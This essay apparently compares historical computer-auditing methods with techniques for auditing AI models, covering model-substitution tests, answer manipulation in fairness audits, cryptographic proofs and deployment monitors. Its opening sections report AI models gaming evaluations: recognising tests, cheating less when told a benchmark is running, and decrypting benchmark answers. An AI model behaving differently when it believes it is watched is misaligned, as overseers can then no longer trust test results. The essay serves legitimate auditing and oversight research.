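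A second AI model, acting as judge, found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. The strength of the internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. An auditor who searches a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested can therefore miss most of what a probe would detect. However, real chats and benchmark questions differ in subject and style as well as in purpose, and the probe may partly be detecting those differences.

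Evaluation awareness has spread quickly. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen in a few months from almost none to nearly the level of American models. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

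The effect of this awareness on behaviour is harder to establish. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with a programming task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice called the findings very tentative. If they hold, an auditor who announces the test to Fable 5.2 will see about a fifth of the cheating that would otherwise occur.

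In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, in which an agent doing a long task ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

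Other evidence also suggests that a test's supposed purpose matters, although the effects are small. In one comparison in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), refusals were about 4 percentage points more common after a model had written that its safety was being tested. When it had written that its abilities were being tested, the difference was under 1 point and not statistically significant. The paper warns that these remarks may not have caused the differences, because the runs being compared may have differed in other ways.

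Developers do not always publish enough to show how evaluation awareness affects their own models. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings, and linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

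Careful operators in the 1970s biased test results in a predictable direction, so an auditor could assume the results looked better than they should. With AI models, the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and on what it infers the test is about, so an auditor cannot correct the score just by lowering it.

### A different model for the auditor

A company that offers a model through an API can send any request to any model. It may do so for ordinary commercial reasons, such as saving money by using a smaller model or a compressed version of the one it offers.

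Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical check for models whose weights are public. The auditor sends the same prompts, several times each, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers within one set. With around ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught 77 per cent of altered versions. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's weights. Compression, hidden watermarks and software errors can all change the answers, so a mismatch does not prove that a service was dishonest. Some of the 11, however, gave answers that differed more from the real model's than a completely different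 model's would have.

A provider can make detection harder by substituting only some of the answers. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from another model. It could also raise false alarms when an honest provider used different software to run the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds a precaution Lainhart and Snyder would have recognised. Its test prompts look like ordinary customer traffic so that the provider cannot pick them out and send them to the genuine model.

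A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), deals with both partial substitution and honest differences in settings. The auditor runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising the text is, meaning how unlikely the model was to produce those words. The score for an answer is

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest differences, such as a higher temperature, tend to shift all the answers' scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores average zero. Answers from a substitute model still tend to stand out after this adjustment. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and compares that count with the count under honest settings.

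The researchers tried the method on 26 honest services, and the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 per cent. When a substitute model produced one answer in ten, the method caught it with 200 requests at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the paper's comparison, adapted versions of the two older tests caught none of the substitutions. With ordinary user settings, though, *API-TAIL* never detected an earlier release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, when it produced one answer in ten.

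All these comparisons need the weights of the claimed model, which the auditor of a closed model does not have. A cryptographic proof that a stated model produced an output would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to supply it.

### Altered answers

A company can also keep the same model but change some of its answers to the auditor. Researchers have mostly studied this in fairness audits, where the auditor compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. A few changes may be enough to hide a violation. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 applications, 200 from each group, and the gap between the approval rates is one percentage point more than the rules allow. Turning one refusal into an approval in the group with the lower rate raises that rate by half a point, so two changed answers bring the gap within the limit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against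 Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the number of changes needed grows with the gap and with the size of the smaller group.

The auditor can check some answers against a reliable source, but will probably miss the changes if the company has made only a few. If the company has changed m of n answers and the auditor knows the true answers to k of the n, the chance of catching at least one change is about 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. With two changes in 400 answers and five known answers, that is about 2.5 per cent.

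Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's choice of questions. The company first answers a much larger set, say 2,000 applications, and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them with a cryptographic method that does not reveal which ones. The company has to change far more answers to be confident of passing, and in calculations on three datasets this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The actual gain may be smaller, because the calculations assumed a number of changes that would be enough for the company to pass, which may be more than it needs. When one group was very small, detection remained unlikely even with 50 known answers.

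An auditor can also check whether the answers are believable. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, gave the auditor a private set of cases with known correct outcomes. The auditor flags the company if its answers contain more errors than a good model should make. The set has to stay private because a company that had seen the cases could choose answers that look both fair and accurate. In experiments with employment records and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Adding test cases eventually prevented this for an easy task, recognising whether a person was smiling, but not for harder tasks, where models make many errors even without manipulation and altered answers can pass for ordinary mistakes.

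*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company using a flexible enough model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy. It argues that regulators need more than black-box access, or some form of certificate. Other researchers have since measured how much access to a model's internals helps.

A second source of answers may help an auditor without deeper access. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, later revised), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved that an auditor who sees only a special interface provided by the company cannot detect manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold, however many queries the auditor sends. But the auditor can compare the interface's answers with what ordinary users see, even if the match is imperfect. In a simulation with census data,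 the auditor guessed people's gender from their names with 94.2 per cent accuracy, and detected manipulation 70 per cent of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries. The auditor must estimate the error rate of such guesses independently, because a company that supplies the figure can set it high enough to hide its own manipulation.

Even if auditors and customers get identical answers, the developer may have chosen the model for its audit results. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer that trains many models and presents the one that looks best. An auditor who reran the training code on the same data would reproduce that model and find nothing wrong. The paper suggests combining an audit of code and data with pre-registration, in which the developer records beforehand how it will choose the model. Hand-edited weights are easier to catch because an auditor with the code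 and data can detect the change, though not through queries alone.

### Changes after the audit

An audit result can also go out of date when the company changes the system. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the company changed the algorithm without notice. EDP auditors faced the same problem whenever a client modified a program, which is partly why Lainhart and Snyder designed their facility to be permanent. The auditor could rerun the tests at any time, and the client could try new programs on the test records before using them on live ones.

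An external AI auditor can repeat a test through the API, and can also look for signs that the model has changed and a repeat is due. According to Gao and colleagues, their method can use an API's own earlier answers as the reference, so the auditor does not need the weights to detect a change. The method can pick up small changes. When they trained a Llama model further on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the examples, even though the prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles.

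The auditor can see from the result that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. A harmless update and the removal of a safety filter could both produce the same result, so the auditor would have to repeat the original tests. An EDP auditor could first consult the client's record of program changes.

### Ordinary accounts and realistic traffic

The nearest AI counterpart to the ITF is testing through ordinary customer accounts. The auditor signs up and pays like any other customer, then sends realistic requests at a normal pace. The answers come from the system customers use, with its current instructions and filters. This makes it harder for the company to give the auditor special treatment, provided it cannot link the accounts to the auditor. It is less effective against evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise an artificial question from any account.

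Developers can make their tests more realistic by reusing real conversations. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method removes the old model's last answer from recent conversations and has a new model write a replacement. Reviewers then look for new kinds of failure and estimate how often each would occur after release. Unlike with an ITF, nothing reaches the user, so the test is safe but cannot show what the user would have done next.

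External auditors do not normally have recent private conversations to replay, but some could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share. OpenAI tested this substitute by having five of its models write new final answers for about 100,000 WildChat conversations and comparing their failures with those in current private traffic. The company noted that the collection might fall short because people may not have shared their more sensitive conversations, and because the way people use AI has changed since it was collected.

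Terms of service hinder testing through ordinary accounts. They may forbid automated queries, multiple accounts or attempts to provoke harmful output, and a company can suspend an account that looks suspicious. An auditor can ask for an exemption, but the company then knows which accounts to watch. The identifying mark that SPLIT needed created much the same difficulty.

Using a public channel also doesn't protect an audit if the company can predict the queries. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who used Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements, to look for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scams than they would have if Meta had relied on its general efforts to remove them.

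Live tests can also affect other people. A fictitious job applicant takes up a recruiter's time, and a test of a social network's moderation may expose real users to abusive posts. An AI agent under test might send emails or buy things. The auditor can intercept these actions, as the old blockages stopped test payments, but the agent may recognize the test if its emails never get replies or its purchases never arrive.

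Some abilities are too dangerous to test on a live system. An auditor cannot responsibly let an agent try to break into a hospital's real network, so the auditor has to build an imitation and accept that the model may recognise it. Realistic traffic cannot replace these tests, because ordinary users seldom create the conditions for the worst failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* makes the same point about OpenAI's replayed conversations, and keeps traditional tests for rare risks.

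## Parallel simulation and independent recomputation

In parallel simulation, the auditor ran the client's real transactions through a second program written for the audit, then compared the two programs' results and looked into the differences. Touche Ross described the second program as one that accepted the same input as the client's, used the same files and was meant to produce the same results. With a test deck or an ITF, by contrast, the auditor ran made-up transactions through the client's own program.

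Touche Ross considered the method more thorough than sampling because the auditor could process whole days or weeks of transactions instead of 1 per cent of them. Mair suggested recalculating a full year of depreciation, which took little computer time, but only selected pay periods for a large payroll.

### Writing the second program

Mair divided the work into six steps. The auditor first decided which of the client's functions mattered to the accounts, such as calculating pay or reporting overdrawn accounts, and then drew a flowchart of the logic. Next, the auditor wrote the program, debugged it on a small part of the live file, and ran it on the full data, which usually took between half an hour and several hours. The last step was to investigate the differences.

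Touche Ross's own audit software, STRATA, shortened the third step. The auditor filled in specification sheets, and the software turned them into a program. According to Mair, this took less than a tenth of the time needed to write the same program in COBOL, the usual business language. After a week's course, an auditor could run the program without help from the client's staff.

Suppose a bank pays 0.5 per cent interest a month and promises to round it to the nearest cent, but its program drops any fraction of a cent. The auditor writes a program that rounds correctly and runs it on the same accounts.

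| Balance | Exact interest | Auditor's program | Bank's program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000.00 | $5.0000 | $5.00 | $5.00 | none |
| $1,234.56 | $6.1728 | $6.17 | $6.17 | none |
| $1,235.50 | $6.1775 | $6.18 | $6.17 | 1 cent |
| $2,719.80 | $13.5990 | $13.60 | $13.59 | 1 cent |

About half of all accounts will have a fraction of half a cent or more. If the bank has 100,000 accounts, the programs disagree on about 50,000 of them, and depositors lose about $500 every time the bank posts interest.

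An auditor who recalculated 25 accounts by hand, to the cent, would almost certainly notice this error too. Parallel simulation is more useful for finding the rare incorrect account that a sample would miss. In a savings fraud like the one Mair described, a full recalculation at a bank of this size would show about 50,000 depositors a cent short and the programmer's account with about $500 too much.

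Many differences turned out to be harmless. One of Mair's payroll simulations flagged employees whose deductions were above the legal minimum, but those employees had asked the company to withhold more. Another flagged pay cheques for workers whose codes showed that the manufacturer had laid them off. This revealed a real fault, because the payroll program never checked whether a person still worked there. Mair warned that auditors who knew little about a system would spend more time on differences that did not matter.

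### Errors that both programs share

The client's real transactions might not include the unusual cases in which a program fails. Reprocessing a full year avoided choosing an unrepresentative week, but it would still miss a fault that no transaction had triggered. Mair addressed this by adding some test-deck transactions to the real ones. The auditor also had to keep the second program up to date, and Touche Ross cautioned that changes to the client's system might force the auditor to rewrite part of that program each year.

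A match between the programs is also only as reliable as the auditor's source for the rules. William Emory's chapter in *A Practical Guide to EDP Auditing* (Hannan, 1982) describes a bank whose EDP auditor took the interest formula from the program's documentation, recalculated the loans with audit software and compared the results. This tested whether the program and its documentation agreed. If the documentation misstated the terms of the loan contracts, both programs would calculate the same wrong amount. This can also happen if the auditor and the programmer misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

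Controlled reprocessing doesn't require the auditor to write a second program. Becker's *Controlled Reprocessing Definition*, an entry in an exam-preparation firm's accounting dictionary, classifies it as a form of parallel simulation in which the auditor reprocesses transactions with an archived copy of the client's own program. If the results differ from those of the normal run, the client may have changed the program or used another one. If they match, the auditor has evidence that the client used the archived version for those transactions. But the archived copy contains the same errors as the original, so at the bank above, both runs would drop the same fractions and the results would match.

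### What an AI auditor could recompute

Mair thought an auditor could sometimes write a useful simulation of a system while knowing little more than that it processed payrolls, because the rules for pay and tax existed outside the program and an experienced auditor knew them. Some AI tasks also have rules that exist outside the system. If a company uses an AI assistant to calculate overtime, the auditor can write an ordinary payroll program and compare its answers with the assistant's.

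Most uses of a language model have no specification from which an auditor could write a second program. The developer produces the model's behaviour by training, and written guidelines, such as an instruction to be helpful but refuse dangerous requests, don't determine the right answer to each question. The auditor also has no real transactions to rerun unless the company provides its logs. An AI auditor who wants to compare results therefore needs another reference.

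### Surrogate models

The auditor can build the reference from the system itself by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs, and fitting a simpler model that imitates them. For a lender's system, this surrogate might be a short decision tree that splits applicants by income and then by debts. The auditor can read the tree, which is impossible with the original, and building it requires only a log of past decisions or black-box access with enough queries.

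Mair's second program could reveal errors in the client's payroll program when their results disagreed. A surrogate is meant to imitate the system, so any disagreement between them is a failure of the surrogate. A good surrogate reproduces the system's mistakes, and the auditor needs some other standard to recognise them.

The usual measure of a surrogate's faithfulness is how often it agrees with the system on inputs that the auditor did not use to build the surrogate. A high rate of agreement can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose the lender refuses everyone from a district that supplies 100 of 10,000 applications. A decision tree that misses this rule but matches the lender's other decisions still agrees with the lender on at least 99 per cent of applications.

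The surrogate can also match the system's decisions while relying on different inputs. If the lender's system uses postcodes, and people in some postcodes earn more, a tree based on income may predict its decisions well, and one based on education might do equally well. The auditor can check the income tree with paired tests that vary only income. If the decisions never change, the tree reflects a correlation rather than the lender's rule. Surrogates are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than as evidence of how a system works.

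Fitting a surrogate model suits narrow decisions. A surrogate that imitated everything a language model does would itself have to be a language model, which the auditor could not interpret either. But an auditor could fit a simple surrogate to one aspect of the model's behaviour, such as which requests it refuses.

### A second model or a panel of people

The auditor can instead give the same questions to another AI model and compare the answers. This too requires only black-box access to the system under audit. The comparison can show that the models disagree, but not which is wrong.

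If the system gets 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the second model has the same error rate but errs independently, their answers will differ on about 38 of the system's 40 mistakes and on about 38 questions that the system got right. The auditor then needs a third source to determine which of the roughly 77 differences are the system's mistakes.

The second model's errors may not be independent of the audited system's, because developers often train models on overlapping collections of text, and some train one model on another's answers. If the system makes 40 mistakes and the second model repeats half of them, those 20 errors will look like agreement. The same problem arises when two programmers misread the same specification. Choosing a model from a different developer may help, but the auditor cannot assume that it removes the overlap.

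A panel of people is less likely to share a model's mistakes, but costs more. If three people each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 answers, the work takes 250 hours. People also disagree, so the auditor should first measure how often they do. If two doctors give different advice in 10 per cent of cases, a system that differs from each of them in 10 per cent of cases is no more of an outlier than they are, though all three could still be wrong about the same patient.

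### Rerunning the stated model

In the AI counterpart of controlled reprocessing, the auditor takes the model the company says it used and reruns it on recorded inputs. The auditor needs the weights, or supervised use of them, and a record of everything that went into the model, including any hidden instructions the company added, the settings, and the random numbers the system used to pick each word. This requires white-box access and some outside-the-box access.

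Even with all of this, the second run may not reproduce the first. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. A machine that keeps three significant figures and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and gets 1,000 again if it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. AI chips keep more figures, but a model performs billions of additions for each word, and their order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the chip is handling. The effects are usually tiny. Occasionally two possible next words are almost equally likely and a tiny difference decides between them, after which the rest of the answer may be completely different.

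The auditor can avoid this problem by checking the recorded answer word by word instead of generating a new one. For each word, the auditor gives the model the recorded text up to that point, calculates the probabilities for the next word, and uses the recorded random number to see which word the model would have picked. If the record is accurate, nearly all the words should match, and the exceptions should be near-ties. Because the auditor has to allow for these exceptions, a provider might be able to use a lightly compressed version of the model without being detected.

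Statistical tests of which model an API is serving need fewer records than rerunning does, but they compare overall patterns and cannot confirm that the model produced a particular answer. Rerunning the model can confirm this. If the auditor kept a secured copy of the model that passed an earlier audit, rerunning can also check whether the live service still uses that model. It does not show that the model's behaviour is acceptable, because a model that gave a patient dangerous advice will give the same advice again, just as the bank's archived program would drop the same fractions.

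### Proofs about training

An auditor who wants to know what went into a model could, in principle, repeat the training. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, note that the developer would have to release the data, the final weights and the starting point for the random numbers, which would expose its trade secrets. Repeating the training also takes about as much computing as the original. The developer could instead give everything to a trusted third party, but both sides would have to agree on one. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also considered methods that let several parties compute jointly on hidden data. They roughly estimate that training even an eight-layer network this way, with protection against cheating, could require sending up to 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000.

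ZKAudit uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer first publishes cryptographic commitments to the training data and the final weights. These commitments keep the data and weights secret but prevent the developer from changing them later. The developer then proves that training on the committed data, from a random or publicly known starting model, produced the committed weights.

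In the second stage, an auditor writes a question as a function of the data and weights. The developer calculates the answer and proves it is correct. The auditor learns the answer and the model's architecture but doesn't see the data or weights. The developer can still refuse a question, such as one whose answer would reveal the training data.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits at cloud-computing prices:

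- Proving the training cost as little as $282 for a model within 1 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary training.
- Estimating where a film recommender ranked a particular item, to check for hidden censorship, cost $0.42 for a margin of 5 percentage points and $10.59 for a margin of 1 point.
- Checking 1,020 training images of flowers for similarity to a copyright holder's work cost $108.
- Measuring how a change to the recommender's inputs would affect its recommendations cost $8,456, because the developer had to prove the training twice.

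The paper compared the last figure with the average cost of a financial audit for a company in the S&P 500 share index, about $13 million. This comparison makes the method look better than it should, because the recommender was a small model trained on ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. The image classifiers were also small, and the paper left language models for future work.

ZKAudit also does not protect against poisoned training data. The proof shows that the developer used the committed data, not that the data are accurate or harmless. Equity Funding could have committed to its file of invented insurance policies and then produced a valid proof that its program had processed all of them.

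An auditor could use such a system to address benchmark contamination. After the developer commits to the training data, the auditor could reveal a set of test questions and ask for a proof that the data contain nothing similar. The developer would learn the questions too late to change that model.

### Proving a test score

Proofs of training have been hard to scale up. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems, including Kaizen (2024), which took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, still describes work on such proofs as an effort to get beyond toy examples.

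Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving how well a finished model scores on the auditor's test, rather than how it was trained. The auditor first chooses the scoring rule and the acceptable range of scores. The auditor then reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to the model's weights, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. Finally, the developer runs the model on the texts and proves the score.

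| System | Model | What the developer proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | One training step | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit (2024) | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | One training step on one image | 328 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | Score on one text | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language model, 13 billion weights | Score on one text | 131 seconds |

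The auditor can check the new proofs in under half a second. The developer also needs about two to three and a half minutes to commit to a model of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, but only once per model. Much of the apparent progress since 2024 comes from proving that a model was run once on a text, which takes far less work than training it. The proof doesn't show where the weights came from.

Liang and colleagues timed the main parts of the calculation separately, on artificial numbers, and added the results, rather than timing a complete audit. At 131 seconds for each text of 512 tokens (words or word fragments), 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole-number form, so an auditor would also want to know how closely that copy matches the model customers use.

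The score is fairly narrow. By default, it measures the probability the model assigns to a given text. For a safety check, the auditor could measure the probability of a refusal, but this differs from having the model write an answer and judging it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes certificates of this general kind as proofs that a model has a property, such as fairness or accuracy, on a given test dataset. The usual limits of test data still apply, so a valid proof can certify a misleading score. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading a certificate as a general guarantee of safety or of a model's origins.

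A certificate for a committed model also does not show that customers receive that model. Liang and colleagues cite two other systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, that can prove this for individual answers. The developer has to produce a new proof for each answer, which takes a lot of computation for a busy service. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, and checking only a sample of the computations for high-volume systems. Where the parties are willing to trust a chip maker, it recommends hardware that runs a program in a protected area of the chip and can confirm which program it ran.

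## Embedded audit modules and monitoring inside the system

An auditor can reprocess transactions only if the client has kept them. By the mid-1970s, companies were moving to online systems, in which staff or customers entered transactions at terminals and the computer updated the records at once. The AICPA's *Management, Control, and Audit of Advanced EDP Systems* (1977) warned that some of these systems might keep a machine-readable trail for only a few hours. One solution was the embedded audit module, the auditors' own code, built into the client's system to select and copy transactions during processing.

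### Evidence that did not last

The task force described a billing system that kept customers' statements in machine-readable form for about two months, then only on microfiche, which stores pages as tiny photographs. An auditor arriving at the end of the year would have had to read most of the statements by eye.

Some systems might leave no documents. The task force imagined a chemical company, Ultimate Corporation, with sensors in its storage vats. When a vat runs low, Ultimate's computer checks four suppliers' prices and orders from one supplier's computer. It then measures the liquid arriving through a pipeline and pays through the bank's computer. An auditor would find no purchase order, delivery note, invoice or cancelled cheque. The task force suggested that the auditor install separate sensors on the pipeline and vats, and ask the bank and the suppliers for their own records of the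 transactions.

Auditors could not make up for weak controls by checking more records. Cash dispensers, for example, usually printed a record of each withdrawal and kept a copy inside. If the bank controlled those copies poorly, a large sample of them would be no more reliable than a small one. Auditors therefore had to know that the controls had worked all year, which a single test could not show.

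Koch (1981), in *Online Computer Auditing Through Continuous and Intermittent Simulation*, proposed running a simulation alongside the live application. The simulation received the same transactions and could check the application's result before the system changed the database or replied to the user. It wrote exceptions to a log, and could also replace the application's result with its own or cancel the transaction.

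### How a module worked

A module needed a place in the client's system where it could monitor transactions. The AICPA task force called these places "audit hooks" and compared them to windows. It wanted suppliers to provide hooks in operating systems, database and communications software, applications, and even hardware.

Suppose a wholesaler's program should refuse any order that would take a customer over their credit limit. The auditor asks for a module just after the credit check that selects every order above $10,000, every order for which a clerk overrode the limit, and a random one in 500 of the rest. The module records the customer, amount, clerk and time for each selected order. Auditors called the file of these records a system control audit review file, or SCARF. The AICPA task force called it an audit log and said that only the auditor should have access to it.

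A snapshot gave more detail about fewer transactions. The system attached a tag to a chosen transaction when it entered, and recorded the relevant data at each important step. The AICPA task force called this "tagging". A snapshot of one order might look like this:

| Stage | What the system records |
|---|---|
| Order entered | $12,000, clerk 14, 10:32 |
| Credit check | Limit $15,000; customer already owes $8,000; order accepted |
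| Account updated | Customer now owes $20,000 |

The auditor can see that the program accepted an order that put the customer $5,000 over the limit, and that the fault is in the credit check. With only the final balance, the auditor would have known just that something had gone wrong.

Modules could also send an immediate alert, for example when somebody used a dormant bank account. In some versions, the transaction could not finish until the security department responded.

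The task force wanted a separate activity log of who had used the system and what they had done. No one should have access to the log of their own actions. For example, staff who changed passwords should not have access to the log of password changes, nor should the auditor have access to the log of the auditor's own use of the database.

### Databases and telephone bills

*Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018, reprinted from 1989) showed how to build audit modules for a relational database, which stores information in linked tables. The modules were sections of code in the application programs that continuously captured information of interest to the auditor and stored it in the database, where the auditor could read it through a special interface. This made the records easy to search, but the auditor depended on the database administrator to protect them.

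*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) describes the best-known early project, the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS), which AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for the telephone company's internal auditors. According to *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996), its first phase avoided embedded modules because code inside a large working system might slow it down. Instead, the billing computers sent copies of their ordinary reports to the auditors' workstation, which extracted the figures and compared them with expected values. The only change to the billing system was an instruction to send the copies. The plan was to add modules later.

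Vasarhelyi gave a fictitious example of how the comparisons worked. A company receives records of long-distance calls on tapes. On average, 2.3 tapes make one dataset, and a dataset contains 130,000 calls. The average price is 71 cents, and 47 per cent of customers get a 25 per cent discount. If those customers make a typical share of the calls, each tape should lead to bills of about

130,000 / 2.3 × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400.

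A much lower total would suggest that the system had lost calls or priced them wrongly. To set an alarm, the auditor also had to know how much the total normally varied, and Vasarhelyi thought most organisations lacked the data and experience to judge this. He recommended four levels of alarm, from minor faults in the audit system itself to crises that top management needed to know about.

CPAS allowed auditors to repeat daily a test they had previously run once a year. But CFO's *The Never Ending Audit* (2002) reported that AT&T tested the system for four years and never put it into use. Other departments had objected, "This is not auditing, it's monitoring", to which Vasarhelyi replied, "Auditing is supervision."

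Continuous auditing in a broader sense did spread. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in which half of the responding firms used some form of it, and most of the others planned to. The survey is weak evidence about the use of embedded modules, because a daily check of copied reports, like the one in CPAS, would also count as continuous auditing.

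### Why modules stayed rare

According to EDP Analyzer, the five most common techniques in the Stanford Research Institute's survey for the Institute of Internal Auditors were audit software packages, tracing the flow of transactions, test data, parallel operations and tagged transactions. Embedded modules were not among them, but tagging also put audit code inside the system, so auditors did not reject that idea altogether.

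The AICPA task force listed extra processing and special programming as the drawbacks of tagging, and cost as the drawback of alerts and audit logs. As with the ITF, adding audit code to a finished system could be extremely expensive, and the task force expected the client's staff to resist it. Vasarhelyi advised auditors to wait to add the code until the company was about to make a major change to the software.

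Standard software might have solved this problem, because a supplier could have built the hooks once for all its customers. In 2005, Roger Debreceny and colleagues described five fraud checks to six suppliers of enterprise software, which runs a company's accounts, purchasing and stock from a shared database. The suppliers considered embedded modules feasible, but their products offered limited support for them, mainly because customers did not ask for it.

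Even after the client had paid for a module, its own staff maintained the system around it. The AICPA task force warned that systems programmers, who looked after the operating system, could switch off a key control such as the password check and so undermine many others. The same people could have stopped a module or edited its file. The task force recommended that somebody else approve changes to the operating system and that a program log them. The log also needed protection from the systems programmers.

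The rules inside a module could also be wrong. Vasarhelyi admitted that there had been very little validation of the rules built into CPAS. An auditor who received no alarms could not tell whether the billing system was working well or the rules were poor.

### An auditor who helps to build controls

It might be too late to add an audit module once a system was finished, but auditors who helped design the system might later have to judge their own work. The AICPA task force wanted auditors, including external ones, to take part in design. Auditors could suggest extra controls, identify unnecessary ones and ask for the records they would need. Management would make the final decision on which controls to adopt.

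EDP Analyzer was more cautious, even about internal auditors. It argued that designers should ask them for advice, but that auditors should not design the controls, because their job was to review and test other people's decisions. Leaving the final say to management does not fully answer this objection, because an auditor who recommended a control still has a reason to conclude that it works. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from designing or installing financial information systems for the public companies they audit.

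The risk depends on what the auditor asks for. An auditor who asks the wholesaler to keep a copy of every large order is not deciding which orders the company should accept. If the module also blocks orders, as Koch's simulation could, it becomes one of the company's controls, and whoever wrote it should not assess it. The objection at AT&T makes more sense given that Vasarhelyi's definition of monitoring went beyond collecting evidence and included giving management the chance to step in promptly.

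The distinction also applies to AI. A developer might hire an outside evaluator to help write the rules for a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and later ask the same evaluator whether the filter is adequate. An evaluator who had only specified which records the developer should keep would have a smaller conflict of interest.

### What AI developers can record

AI developers have several ways to monitor a model while customers use it. They differ in how far inside the system they reach.

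| AI monitor | What it can record | Nearest EDP counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment log | Prompts, answers, times, accounts and an agent's actions | Activity log |
| Output classifier | A score for each answer, and whether the system blocked it | Selection rule in an embedded module |
| Reader of written reasoning | A verdict on the steps the model writes before answering | Snapshot |
| Activation probe | A score calculated from the model's internal activations | Module attached to a hook inside the program |

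A company that builds a product on another developer's model can log everything it sends to the model and receives back, so its external auditor can inspect prompts, answers and actions without the developer's help. The activations stay on the developer's computers, and the developer may also withhold the model's written reasoning or provide only a summary. The auditor depends on the developer for those records, just as the EDP auditor depended on the client's programmers to install a module.

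Records of AI use can also be short-lived, partly for privacy. Developers often delete logs after a fixed period, and some business customers insist that the developer keep none. An auditor who arrives six months after an incident may find only the entries that a monitor flagged at the time.

### Detection and false alarms

In early 2025, Anthropic published test results for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers and block those that would help with, for example, chemical weapons. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, 86 per cent succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent against the protected one. The classifiers raised refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

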